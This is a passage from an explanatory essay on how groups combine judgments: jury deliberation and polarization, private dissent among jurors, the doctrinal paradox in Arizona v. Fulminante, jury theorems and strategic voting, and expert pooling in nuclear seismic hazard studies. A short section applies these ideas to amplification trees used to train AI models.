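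The other explanation is that a group leaning one way will mostly voice arguments for that side. Suppose a case offers nine arguments for a heavy award and three against, and each juror thinks of three for and one against. Before the discussion, each juror knows two more arguments for than against. After a full discussion, everyone knows all twelve arguments, and the difference is six. A juror who bases the award on that difference will now want a heavier award than anybody did at the start.

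That may be the right response. In the urn game, a player who sees two red balls should be more confident than a player who sees one, and jurors who exchange independent evidence should become more confident too. Becoming more confident is a mistake only if the arguments overlap, as when several restate the same objection to the company's conduct. The Phoenix data cannot show which happened, because nobody knows the correct punitive award in any of the 15 cases. Schkade and colleagues accept that they cannot show jury awards were worse than individual ones, apart from being harder to predict.

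Neither explanation shows why awards rose so much more than they fell. Sunstein and colleagues attribute the difference to a "rhetorical asymmetry", in which arguments for a higher award tend to persuade people more than arguments for a lower one. The dollar scale also has a floor but no ceiling, and nothing on it shows what dollar amount counts as a severe punishment. Schkade and colleagues compare setting awards on this scale to experiments in which people rate the loudness of tones with numbers but have no reference tone. People's numbers in those experiments vary widely even if they hear the tones alike.

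Juries that gave the same rating converted it into very different dollar amounts. Of the 90 juries that gave a rating of exactly 4, or "substantial" punishment, a tenth awarded $200,000 or less, a tenth awarded $5 million or more, and one awarded $100 million. Agreeing on a rating first did little to narrow the range. Schkade and colleagues therefore suggest that courts could ask juries only for the rating and convert it into dollars by a fixed formula. They also suggest, half-jokingly, that courts could forbid deliberation and take the mean of the jurors' separate awards.

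### Exxon's support and the objections to the study

Schkade and colleagues acknowledge that Exxon supported the Phoenix research, but state that the analysis and conclusions are their own. At the time, Exxon was appealing against about $5 billion in punitive damages for the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska. According to Vidmar's *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform* (2004), the company later cited work from the research programme in that litigation.

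The US Supreme Court cited some of this work in passing in 2001. In its 2008 ruling on Exxon's own case, the court listed the Phoenix study and several others in a footnote but declined to rely on any of them because Exxon had paid for part of the research. The blog post *Exxon-tainted research?* reproduces the footnote. *Academic Integrity and Legal Scholarship in the Wake of Exxon Shipping* (Epstein and Clarke, 2010) argues that courts should not decide whether to trust a study by its funding alone, but should ask, as scientists do, whether the work is reliable, valid and transparent.

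Vidmar raises objections of that kind. Real jurors hear witnesses and see documents for days or weeks, and they decide that the defendant is liable before they consider punishment. The Phoenix jurors were given a short summary and told that somebody else had found the defendant liable. In a real trial the defence can also present evidence about punishment and propose a lower figure. Real punitive awards are much smaller relative to compensation. The median in 270 Florida cases was about 0.7 times the compensation, while the median Phoenix jury's $4 million award for the allergy tablets was 20 times.

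Vidmar cites an experiment with a more realistic trial, a two-and-a-half-hour video in which actors played the judge and lawyers in a courtroom. Juries' awards varied much less than the awards their members had chosen before deliberating. This conflicts with the Phoenix experiment, where juries' awards covered a wider dollar range than individuals' awards did. A fuller trial may give jurors a better basis for choosing a figure, but the two experiments differed in too many ways to isolate the cause.

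Given these objections, nobody should use the Phoenix figures to predict court awards. The objections are weaker against the finding that discussion makes people's judgments more extreme, because many earlier experiments, which Exxon did not fund, found the same on quite different subjects.

### Requested damages as an anchor

The lawyer for the child's family in the allergy tablets case asked for a high award without naming a sum, but lawyers in real trials often name one. Hastie, Schkade and Payne tested the effect of naming a sum in *Juror Judgments in Civil Cases* (1999), another of the studies in the Supreme Court's footnote. They showed people eligible for jury service a video summary of a lawsuit over environmental damage and varied the closing argument. Some heard the plaintiffs' lawyer suggest between $15 million and $50 million in punitive damages, and others heard between $50 million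 and $150 million. The median award was $15 million in the first group and $50 million in the second. Roughly tripling the request therefore roughly tripled the median award, although the facts of the case were identical.

A lawyer's request for a specific sum gives jurors the reference point that the dollar scale lacks, and may well bring their figures closer together. Their agreement is not evidence that the figure is sound. Because every juror hears the same request, adding more jurors would not remove its effect. The opposing lawyer can name a lower figure, a protection that most surveys and questionnaires lack, but the experiment did not test how well this works.

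### Private verdicts in 367 felony trials

The best evidence on whether real jurors believe their own verdicts comes from a survey in four urban courts: Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC. In 2000 and 2001, court staff gave questionnaires to the jurors in serious criminal cases, and 92% replied. Waters and Hans (2009), in *A Jury of One*, analysed the answers of 3,497 jurors from the 367 trials with enough data. Jurors reported what their verdict would have been if the decision had been "entirely up to you as a one-person jury".

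Of these jurors, 351 (10%) would have decided against the majority of their jury, and 38% of juries included at least one such dissenter. The paper's abstract gives the figure for jurors as over a third, but that is close to the share of juries. The 38% is the most cautious count, based on comparing each juror's answer with the overall outcome of the trial. Comparing answers with the verdict on the first charge raises the share to 46%, and comparing them with the jury's final vote raises it to 54%.

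Few of these disagreements were visible from outside the jury room. About 6% of criminal juries in US state courts hang, meaning they cannot agree on a verdict. The survey suggests the rate isn't higher because most dissenters give in. Of the 351 dissenters, only 82 held out and hung their jury, while the other 269 went along with a verdict they would not have reached alone.

Dissent was concentrated in certain trials. If each juror had had an independent 10% chance of dissenting, about 60% of juries would have included a dissenter, more than actually did. Some cases probably left more room for doubt than others, and dissenters tended to find the evidence harder to understand. On juries that reached a verdict, dissenters were most often alone, while half of the hung juries had three or more.

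The dissenters who conformed were less sure of themselves than other jurors. Only 17% of them kept the same position from the first vote to the last, compared with 43% of holdouts and 45% of the majority. They also found the decision harder and felt they had less time to express their views. Both these dissenters and the holdouts were more likely than other jurors to report that one or two people dominated the discussion.

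Dissenters were also more likely to report a secret ballot on their jury: about 53% of holdouts and 47% of conforming dissenters did, compared with 37% of majority jurors. Among dissenters who favoured acquittal, those on juries with a secret ballot were more likely to hold out, even after Waters and Hans controlled for other differences. This would fit Delphi's assumption that anonymity protects minority views. But juries may also turn to secret ballots because they are already divided, and a survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

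Waters and Hans acknowledge that the question is ambiguous. Some jurors may have reported what they thought before deliberating, so some of the 269 may have changed their minds rather than given in. Others may have reported what they would have done if the law had allowed it, since dissenters were more likely to consider the legally correct outcome unfair. The survey therefore gives good evidence that a unanimous verdict often conceals disagreement, but only a rough idea of how much.

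### Whether deliberation matters

Kalven and Zeisel, who led the first large study of real juries, thought deliberation rarely changed the result. They interviewed jurors from 225 trials to reconstruct the first ballot and found that the side with the majority on that ballot won more than 90% of the time. In *The American Jury* (1966), they compared deliberation to developing a photograph, which makes the picture visible but doesn't change it.

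Later researchers have repeatedly found the same pattern. In the four-court survey, 89% of juries convicted when a large majority, such as eight of twelve, favoured conviction on the first vote, and 87% acquitted when a large majority favoured acquittal. Courts could have reached most of the same verdicts in far less time by counting first votes.

Waters and Hans nevertheless reject Kalven and Zeisel's conclusion. About 62% of jurors reported changing their minds at least once during the case, and 24% did so during deliberation, more than at any other stage. Another 20% did not lean towards either side until deliberation began. Juries whose first vote was close could also have gone either way, and 80% of them still reached a verdict.

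The timing of the first vote further weakens Kalven and Zeisel's argument. On a scale from 1 (the very beginning of deliberation) to 6 (the very end), the average answer was 3, so many juries had evidently talked for a while before voting. Their first ballots already reflected that discussion, so agreement between the first ballot and the verdict cannot show that discussion had no effect. To show that, jurors would have to vote before anyone spoke, as Delphi panellists do.

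However, deliberation can change jurors' minds without improving their judgment. It allows them to correct one another's mistakes and compare interpretations of the evidence, but it also exposes them to pressure to conform, which the 269 dissenters may have felt. Because there is no independent record of the correct verdicts in felony trials, the survey cannot show how often each effect prevailed.

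Courts have traditionally forbidden jurors to discuss the evidence until they have heard all of it. Arizona relaxed this rule in 1995 and allowed researchers to test the change by random assignment. Early discussion could favour the side that presents its case first. In the four-court survey, more than 37% of jurors began to lean during the prosecution's evidence and only 15% during the defence's. Jurors who talked during the prosecution's evidence would have had little else to discuss. Kerr and Jung tested early discussion with mock juries in *Should Jurors Be Allowed to Discuss Trial Evidence Before Deliberation?* (2018) and found that it can bias the verdict. Jurors who have told like-minded colleagues which way they lean have a position to defend, which makes it harder to hear the other side with an open mind than if they had kept their leaning private.

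### Whether juries lean towards acquittal

Kalven and Zeisel also asked the judges in about 3,500 trials how they would have decided. Judge and jury agreed in 78% of them. The jury was more lenient in 19% and more severe in 3%. This comparison doesn't show that deliberation makes juries lenient, because jurors may already be more lenient than judges when they enter the jury room.

In experiments on mock jury deliberation published in 1988, MacCoun and Kerr found that a minority favouring acquittal could win over the majority more easily than a minority favouring conviction could. The legal standard could explain this, because a juror who wants to acquit only has to persuade the others that there is a reasonable doubt, while a juror who wants to convict has to remove every such doubt. If so, the asymmetry may make verdicts more accurate, since it brings juries closer to the standard they are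 supposed to apply.

Devine and other researchers looked for the same effect in real juries in 2004 and did not find it. The verdicts in the four-court survey do not show it either, as large majorities for conviction prevailed 89% of the time and large majorities for acquittal 87%. The effect does appear among the dissenters. Of the 167 who wanted to acquit when the majority wanted to convict, 35% held out, compared with 12.5% of the 184 who wanted to convict when the majority wanted to acquit.

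These results are compatible, because a holdout for acquittal can prevent a conviction without persuading anybody. The case then ends in a hung jury, which does not count as a win for acquittal. The difference between mock and real trials may also matter. Experimenters usually choose evenly balanced cases, since they would learn nothing from one with an obvious answer, whereas a real jury with a large majority on the first vote has probably heard a more one-sided case. An asymmetry would most affect closely split juries, but the survey's figures for those juries combine convictions with acquittals. There is reasonably good evidence that people hold out for acquittal more readily than for conviction, but only weak evidence that this changes many verdicts.

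### Hidden profiles

Discussion should be most useful when each member of a group knows something the others do not. Psychologists test this with hidden profile experiments. They divide the facts among the members so that the best option looks inferior to each member alone, and the group can recognise it only by combining what its members know.

Suppose four people have to choose between two candidates. A has eight strengths and B has four, all equally important. Everyone knows all four of B's strengths. Each person also knows two of A's, and no two people know the same ones. Every member therefore prefers B, by four strengths to two, although A has twice as many. They would vote unanimously for the wrong candidate. A Delphi panel would also choose B unanimously in its first round, and the panellists would learn from the feedback only that they agreed.

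Discussion does not necessarily reveal the truth, because facts that more members know are more likely to come up. If each member has a 40% chance of mentioning each fact they know, a fact known to only one member has a 40% chance of coming up. A fact known to all four members has a chance of 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%. On average, the group will hear roughly 3.5 of B's four strengths but only 3.2 of A's eight, so members who initially preferred B will hear little reason to reconsider.

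Stasser and Titus ran the classic experiment in 1985. Groups of four students read descriptions of three candidates for student body president, one of whom was the best choice given all the information. When every member received all of it, 83% of groups chose that candidate. When the experimenters scattered the best candidate's strengths among the members, so that each group still had all the information but no single member did, fewer than a quarter chose that candidate.

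Jurors are less exposed to this problem than most groups because they all sit through the same trial, but they still notice and remember different things and bring different experience to the case. An amplification scheme whose participants see only their own questions scatters information by design. It then depends on somebody asking the subquestion that brings out the isolated fact, and a person who already finds the wrong answer convincing has little reason to ask it.

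## Voting rules: Arizona v. Fulminante and the unanimity requirement

Delphi panels and juries can go wrong because members follow one another, share a bias or leave out facts. The rule that turns their votes into a decision can also produce a result that most members reject, even when nobody has made a mistake.

Suppose three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's conduct breached it.

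| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge applies the law correctly. Two of the three judges accept each premise, and together the premises make the defendant liable, yet two of the three conclude that the defendant is not liable. The result depends on whether the court counts votes on the premises or on the conclusion. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. The contract example comes from *The One and the Many* (Kornhauser and Sager, 1993).

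The paradox arises because only judge A belongs to both majorities. With more premises, a majority can accept every premise even though nobody accepts the conclusion. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe three employees who vote on giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each supports the purchase only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. If each employee rejects a different premise, all three premises win by two votes to one, but nobody supports the purchase.

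If each of three judges were equally likely to hold any of the four possible combinations of views on two premises, 6 of the 64 possible sets of votes (about 9%) would produce the conflict. For very large panels, the share approaches 25%. Real judges do not choose at random, but this suggests the paradox is common enough to matter when opinion is evenly divided.

### Nine justices and three questions

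An Arizona jury convicted Oreste Fulminante of murdering his 11-year-old stepdaughter, and the trial judge sentenced him to death. The jury had heard about two confessions. Fulminante made the first in prison to Anthony Sarivola, a paid FBI informant who had offered to protect him from other prisoners if he told the truth. He made the second after his release to Sarivola's future wife, Donna. The Arizona Supreme Court ordered a new trial without the prison confession, and the state appealed.

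In *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court justices had to decide whether Sarivola had coerced Fulminante's prison confession. If he had, they had to decide whether using a coerced confession can ever be a harmless error or always requires a new trial. An error is harmless if the state shows beyond a reasonable doubt that it did not contribute to the conviction. If using a coerced confession could be harmless, they also had to decide whether it was in this case.

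The table shows each justice's answers and the outcome those answers imply.

| Justices | Coerced? | Can the error be harmless? | Harmless here? | New trial? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, Marshall, Blackmun, Stevens | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Scalia | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kennedy | No | Yes | No | No |
| Rehnquist, O'Connor | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Souter | No | Yes | No position | No |
| Majority | Yes, 5–4 | Yes, 5–4 | No, 5–3 | No, 5–4 |

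A vote on the outcome alone would have gone 5–4 against a new trial, but the court ordered one because of Kennedy's vote. He thought the confession was voluntary, so on his own view the conviction should have stood. But he noted that no single majority agreed on all three questions, and he accepted the holding of five other justices that the confession was coerced. He did so to give the Arizona court "a clear mandate" in a capital case. Because he also thought the error was not harmless, the result was a new trial.

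The four justices who wanted an automatic new trial also deferred to a majority they disagreed with. After losing on whether such an error can be harmless, they assessed whether this one was. Unlike Kennedy's, their concession did not change the outcome they supported.

The justices disagreed about whether the error was harmless largely because they disagreed about whether the two confessions were independent evidence. Chief Justice Rehnquist thought it was a classic case of harmless error, since the jury had also heard a second, more detailed confession. White, writing for the majority on this point, said that jurors may have believed each confession because of the other. Donna Sarivola was close to Anthony, and both had ended up in the federal Witness Protection Program. The prosecutor had also conceded that the circumstantial evidence was "a little short" of proof. Clemen and Winkler's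 point about dependent sources applies here too, since two confessions reported by a couple may be worth little more than one.

Kornhauser and Sager recommend that judges confront the paradox openly and hold a "metavote" on whether to decide by issue or by outcome. They would first discuss questions such as whether the issues are independent and how serious the consequences are. This would be more transparent than leaving the choice to one justice. But judges who know which outcome each method would produce could vote for the method that gives the outcome they want. In Fulminante's case, the five justices whose views favoured letting the conviction stand could have voted to decide by outcome.

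### List and Pettit's theorem

Courts cannot solve the problem by replacing majority voting with a similar rule. List and Pettit consider a group of at least two people who judge two separate claims, and also whether both claims are true together. Each person's judgments are rational in the sense that they cover every question, do not contradict one another and include whatever follows from them. List and Pettit look for a rule that always gives the group a set of judgments with the same qualities, and they set three conditions:

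- The rule works for every possible combination of rational judgments that members might hold (universal domain).
- It doesn't matter which member holds which judgments (anonymity).
- The rule treats all questions alike, so two claims with the same supporters receive the same answer (systematicity).

List and Pettit prove that no rule can satisfy all three conditions. The contract case shows why. Two judges accept that the contract was valid, two accept that there was a breach, and two accept that these claims are not both true. A rule that ignores the judges' identities and the content of the question can use only the number of supporters, which is two for each claim, so it must accept all three claims or reject all three. If it accepts them, the group contradicts itself, and if it rejects them, the group must hold that there was no valid contract and no breach, but also that there were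 both. The argument does not assume majority voting. List and Pettit extend it to larger panels by adding pairs of judges with opposite views, and a similar argument covers panels with an even number of judges.

The theorem is about what a voting rule can guarantee, and many sets of votes produce no inconsistency. List and Pettit call systematicity a demanding condition. They also describe a case where an odd number of people can line up in a single order so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side and everyone who says no is on the other. The majority's answers then match those of the person in the middle, so they are as consistent as that person's. Discussion might bring a group closer to such an arrangement, but it isn't guaranteed to.

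### Ways out of the paradox

One solution is for the court to vote only on the premises, here the contract and the breach, and draw the conclusion that follows. This gives up systematicity, because the court no longer votes on the conclusion separately, but it provides a decision with consistent reasons. But people may disagree about which claims are premises. A judge may be more confident that the defendant is not liable than that either premise is true, and infer that one of the premises is false.

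Deciding by conclusion respects the majority on the question that has practical consequences, but the group may then be unable to give majority reasons for its decision without contradicting itself. Juries usually avoid this problem by giving no reasons, which makes their verdicts harder for courts to review. White argued that a coerced confession can never be harmless, partly because nobody can know how much weight the jury gave it.

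A group can also fix an order, vote on one question at a time and let earlier answers limit later ones. List and Pettit give the example of a political party that votes to cut taxes in January and to spend more on defence in June, and then has to decide in September whether to cut other spending. Suppose the party has ruled out borrowing, so it cannot do the first two without also cutting other spending. It has three equal factions:

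| Faction | Cut taxes? | Spend more on defence? | Cut other spending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blue | Yes | No | No |
| Green | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each faction's plan is affordable, but the majority positions on the three issues are not affordable together, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses which majority to overrule. If the party votes in the order given, it must cut other spending, although two of the three factions oppose this. If it votes on defence last, it must give up the defence increase, and if it votes on taxes last, it must give up the tax cut.

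Alternatively, a group can accept only claims with very broad support. List and Pettit report that if a group votes on k claims and accepts only those supported by more than (k − 1)/k of its members, the accepted claims are always consistent. Fewer than 1/k of the members reject any one accepted claim, so at least one member, whose own judgments are consistent, must accept them all. However, the group may reach no answer. The contract case has three claims, so each would need more than two-thirds support, and the court would settle none of them. With eleven claims, each would need the support of more than 10/11 of the group (about 91%).

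### The Condorcet jury theorem

Whether a group votes on the premises or the conclusion also affects how often it is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* traces the Condorcet jury theorem to 1785. The theorem implies that as independent voters are added, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and zero if each is more likely to be wrong. If each voter is right 60% of the time, going from eleven voters to 101 raises the majority's accuracy from 75% to about 98%. If each is right 40% of the time, the same increase lowers it from 25% to about 2%.

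Suppose that eleven judges hear the contract case and each has an independent 60% chance of being right about each premise. If the defendant really is liable, the majority is right about both premises 57% of the time. But a single judge accepts both premises only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), so if they vote directly on the conclusion, a majority finds the defendant liable only 17% of the time. Condorcet's theorem implies that adding judges would lower that figure further, because each judge is more likely to be wrong than right about the conclusion.

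Deciding by premises leads to more errors when the defendant is not liable. If the contract was valid but not breached, the court wrongly finds liability 19% of the time when it decides by premises and 3% of the time when it decides by conclusion. Neither method is always more accurate, and the choice between them depends partly on whether it is worse to find liability wrongly or to miss it.

In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that the jury theorem's two assumptions, independence and competence, are in tension, partly because voters often owe their competence to shared evidence, which can mislead them all at once. Suppose the evidence is sound in nine cases out of ten, and each voter is right 64% of the time when it is sound and 24% of the time when it is misleading. Each voter is then right 60% of the time overall, but even an enormous crowd would be right only 90% of the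 time. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that huge groups appear infallible only because of unjustified assumptions, but they defend the more modest claim that larger groups are more reliable.

### Strategic voting under unanimity

These calculations assume that people vote for what they believe, but voters who think about how the rule works may not. Some courts require a unanimous vote to convict, partly to protect innocent defendants, since a single doubtful juror can prevent a conviction. In 1998, the game theorists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued that this requirement can lead jurors to convict more innocent people.

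Suppose six jurors cannot talk to each other, and each has a private clue that is right 70% of the time. Guilt and innocence are initially equally likely, and the jurors want to convict whenever guilt is more likely than not. They acquit unless all six vote to convict. A juror whose clue suggests innocence can therefore affect the result only if the other five vote to convict. If those five are following their clues, five clues point to guilt and one to innocence, so the juror should vote to convict too.

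But if everybody reasoned like this, all six would always convict, and their votes would carry no information about their clues. In equilibrium, where no juror can do better by changing strategy, jurors whose clue suggests guilt always vote to convict, and those whose clue suggests innocence do so 65% of the time. Five votes to convict are then just strong enough evidence of guilt to balance the sixth juror's clue of innocence.

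| Rule and behaviour | Chance of convicting an innocent defendant | Chance of acquitting a guilty one |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, jurors follow their clues | 0.07% | 88% |
| Unanimity, jurors vote strategically | 19% | 48% |
| Four votes out of six, jurors follow their clues | 7% | 26% |

In this example, unanimity with strategic jurors produces more wrong verdicts than the four-vote rule, whether the defendant is innocent or guilty. The size of the effect depends heavily on how sure jurors want to be before convicting. If they convict only when at least 90% certain, the chance that a unanimous jury convicts an innocent defendant falls from 19% to about 0.4%.

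Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the theory with laboratory juries of three and six people. They varied whether conviction required a majority or unanimity, and whether jurors could deliberate. Under unanimity, a large share of jurors voted to convict even though their private information suggested innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. But contrary to the theory, the juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule.

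Guarnaschelli and colleagues could explain both results with a model in which people sometimes make mistakes. Mistakes matter a lot under unanimity because a single vote to acquit prevents a conviction. In the six-juror example, suppose jurors whose clue suggests innocence vote to convict 50% of the time instead of 65%, and jurors whose clue suggests guilt mistakenly vote to acquit 5% of the time. A unanimous jury then convicts about 7% of innocent defendants instead of 19%. Under the four-vote rule, jurors who mistakenly vote against their clue 5% of the time convict about 9% of innocent defendants. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people vote strategically, but it counts against the claim that strategic voting makes unanimity dangerous for innocent defendants.

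The theory also leaves out that jurors talk before they vote and that a split jury usually leads to a mistrial instead of an acquittal. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds each of these features to the model and identifies general conditions under which jurors have no reason to vote against their own judgment. Under those conditions, unanimity produces fewer errors than any other voting rule. With mistrials possible, a juror's vote can also change the outcome when the other five want to acquit, so the juror can no longer assume that the others have seen evidence of guilt. The four-court survey found that real jurors do sometimes vote against their private view, but they may be giving in to the majority rather than calculating when their vote counts.

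### Inconsistent and compounding answers in a tree

In an amplification tree, the votes on the premises determine the conclusion. If several judges vote on each leaf question in the contract case, the person one level up learns that the contract was valid and that there was a breach, and concludes that the defendant is liable. That person can't know that most of the judges would have rejected this conclusion, because nobody asked them. If developers also ask the judges about liability, they get three majority answers that cannot all be true. A model trained on all three learns to accept the premises and reject the conclusion that follows from them.

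Whoever splits the question has the same kind of power as the person who sets the order of the party's votes, because a different choice of subquestions could lead the same judges to the opposite answer. In iterated amplification, H splits the question at first, and later the model that imitates H does.

Leaf answers can conflict even if only one judge answers each question. Suppose a clause in the contract is ambiguous. One judge may find the contract valid by reading the clause narrowly, while another finds a breach by reading it broadly. Both answers are defensible, but no single reading supports both. The person combining the answers would notice this only if the judges explained how they had read the clause.

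Even consistent answers are useful only if enough of them are right. If errors are independent and each step is right 95% of the time, the chance that every step is right falls from 77% with five steps to about 60% with ten. For all ten to be right 95% of the time, each would have to be right about 99.5% of the time. Repeated voting at each node could help, to the extent that voters don't make the same errors.

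Shared errors make an average of several judges' answers less accurate, but they make a chain of steps more likely to be right throughout, because the mistakes fall on the same cases and leave more of the others free of error. If each of the ten steps is right 95% of the time, the whole chain is right 95% of the time when the steps always fail together, but only half the time when no two ever fail together. Developers therefore cannot infer the accuracy of the whole from the accuracy of the individual steps, and would have to check complete answers as well as leaf answers.

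## Expert elicitation: two seismic hazard studies and the weighting of experts

Courts and juries usually vote on questions with two possible answers, but engineers who build a nuclear power plant need a number, such as the chance that strong shaking will hit the site in a given year. Where records of large earthquakes are scarce, analysts estimate that number by pooling experts' probabilities. In the 1980s, two American organisations did this for largely the same plants and got very different results.

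In 1982, the US Geological Survey advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to assess the likelihood of large earthquakes along the eastern seaboard, where one had struck Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886. The NRC paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to study all 69 sites with operating nuclear plants east of the Rocky Mountains. The NRC also recommended that the power companies commission their own study, which the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) carried out for 56 of the sites.

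In both studies, experts estimated seismicity, which is where earthquakes start and how often each zone produces earthquakes of each size. Both studies also needed estimates of ground motion, which is how hard the ground shakes at a given distance from an earthquake of a given size. Livermore questioned 11 seismicity experts and five ground-motion experts individually. EPRI grouped its seismicity experts into six teams and had its own analysts choose and weight three ground-motion models.

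The two studies ranked the sites in roughly the same order, but Livermore's mean hazard was consistently higher, sometimes by orders of magnitude, according to the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. In 1993, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, EPRI and the US Department of Energy set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to recommend better methods. Its report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), noted that the two studies' medians differed much less than their means.

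### How a question inflated the hazard

In 1987, Livermore attributed the gap to three differences in the calculations: the smallest earthquake each study counted, the ground-motion models, and a correction for local site conditions that only Livermore applied. But as the National Research Council points out, these differences do not explain why competent experts supplied such different inputs. A better explanation emerged in 1992 and 1993, when Livermore went back to its experts and asked its questions differently.

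Seismologists describe the earthquakes in a zone with the line log N = a − bm, where N is the number of earthquakes expected at magnitude m. In the 1980s, Livermore sent its experts questionnaires asking for a, b and the uncertainty in each. These uncertainties are linked because, if an expert knows roughly how many small earthquakes a zone produces, a steeper slope b requires a higher starting point a. Analysts who treat a and b as unrelated include many lines that contradict the records, and these lines diverge most at large magnitudes.

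Suppose an expert knows the number of magnitude 4 earthquakes to within a standard deviation of 0.1 on the logarithmic scale, and the slope b also to within 0.1. At magnitude 7, three units higher, the standard deviation is √(0.1² + 0.3²), or 0.32, which is a factor of about two. The same beliefs imply a standard deviation of 0.41 for the intercept a. If analysts combine a and b as though they were independent, the standard deviation at magnitude 7 becomes √(0.41² + 0.7²), or 0.81, a factor of 6.5. The median number of earthquakes stays the same. But if the uncertainty follows a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the mean rises from 1.3 times the median to 5.8 times, more than quadrupling even though the expert's beliefs have not changed.

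*Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for 69 Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (Sobel, 1993) describes the new procedure. Livermore interviewed the seismicity experts, showed them curves drawn from the historical record, and asked directly how many earthquakes they expected at two magnitudes. The experts' preferred values hardly changed, but their uncertainty fell substantially at every magnitude. Livermore also asked the ground-motion experts how strong the shaking would be at specific magnitudes and distances. Together, the changes cut the mean hazard by a factor of 5 to 30 for shaking at a fifth of the acceleration of gravity.

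Some accounts of the dispute blame one of the five ground-motion experts, who expected much stronger shaking than the others. Sobel reports the effect of each group of inputs, but not of that expert alone. The new inputs from all the ground-motion experts together reduced the mean hazard by a factor of ten at some sites and not at all at others. The new seismicity inputs, which did not come from the ground-motion experts, reduced it by a factor of about five. One extreme expert may explain much of the excess at some plants, but not all of it.

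Livermore changed several things at once, including the questions, the interviews and the evidence it showed the experts. Before asking again, it also explained what had gone wrong, which may have encouraged the experts to narrow their ranges. The National Research Council nevertheless holds that the new elicitation resolved the problem, because the remaining gap between its results and EPRI's was small. More cautiously, Budnitz and colleagues conclude that most such differences come from procedure rather than seismology, but write that nobody had found a completely satisfactory explanation for this one. They did not look for specific errors in either study.

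### Linear and geometric pooling

The pooling rule can make a disagreement between experts look larger or smaller. Suppose four experts put the annual chance of a damaging earthquake at 1 in a million, and a fifth puts it at 100 in a million. The table shows the pooled answer, in chances per million, for this case and for two variations on the fifth expert's estimate.

| Fifth expert's estimate | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Median |
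|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.8 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 200.8 | 4.0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 |

Linear pooling takes the arithmetic mean, so the fifth expert supplies 96% of the total in the first row. An equally extreme low estimate, in the last row, has little effect. Geometric pooling multiplies the five estimates and takes the fifth root, so a hundredfold difference has the same proportional effect in either direction. But if any expert answers zero, the pooled estimate is zero. The median does not depend on how extreme the fifth expert's estimate is.

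The arithmetic mean can be the right choice. If each expert is equally likely to be right, there is a one-in-five chance that the true risk is 100 in a million, and the overall probability is 20.8 in a million. A regulator who prefers a lower figure needs a reason to think the fifth expert is less likely to be right than the others. Livermore's inflated ranges were a different problem, because the high values came partly from how the analysts handled the answers.

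### Underconfident averages and extremizing

Averaging can also leave a group less confident than its evidence warrants. Suppose two forecasters start from even odds, and each sees an independent clue that is right 70% of the time. If both clues point to the event, each forecaster says 70%, and their average is 70%. But the two clues together make the odds (7/3)², or about 5.4 to one, a probability of 84%. The average is too low even though each forecaster is calibrated. Ranjan and Gneiting proved in 2010 that any weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is underconfident, and therefore uncalibrated.

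Extremizing corrects for this by pushing the pooled probability away from 50%. A common method raises the odds to a power greater than one. A power of two turns 70% into 84%, which is right for the two forecasters with separate clues. If both had seen the same clue, 70% would have been right and extremizing would have made the pooled forecast overconfident. The correct power therefore depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. Analysts can estimate it from past forecasts, as researchers did in a forecasting tournament for US intelligence agencies in the early 2010s.

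The same correction can give absurd results for rare events. Squaring the odds of 20.8 in a million gives about four in ten billion. Extremizing treats 50% as the neutral starting point, but someone who knew nothing else about a site would not assume an even chance of a damaging earthquake every year. Extremizing also makes the pooled answer worse if the individual forecasters are overconfident, because averaging then partly corrects their errors.

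### The SSHAC process

Budnitz and colleagues did not want a formula to settle how much weight an extreme expert receives. They proposed that experts stop acting as proponents of their own theories and become evaluators, who weigh all the theories in the field. For the most complex questions, the process has two stages:

1. The experts study the same data and debate the competing models in workshops. Each then gives a personal estimate and its uncertainty.
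2. Each expert estimates what the whole community of specialists would conclude if all of them had the same information and had taken part in the same discussions.

A technical facilitator/integrator runs the debates, questions the experts individually and produces the final probability distribution. This makes one person or a small team clearly responsible for the result. In the 1980s, some of Livermore's and EPRI's experts felt disconnected from the final figures.

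The process does not require the experts to agree on which model is correct. In trial workshops on ground motion, they disagreed about which model they would use if they could use only one. But when Budnitz and colleagues asked them to spread weights across the models, their weights were remarkably similar.

The facilitator aims to create conditions in which every expert can have equal weight, but may reduce the weight of someone whose view is rare in the wider field. The committee describes an expert in an earlier study who was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity would occur throughout the northwestern United States. Equal weighting on a five-person panel would give that expert a weight of one in five, but the committee would allow one in a hundred if only one specialist in a hundred shares the view. In the example above, this change would reduce the arithmetic mean from 20.8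 to about 2 in a million.

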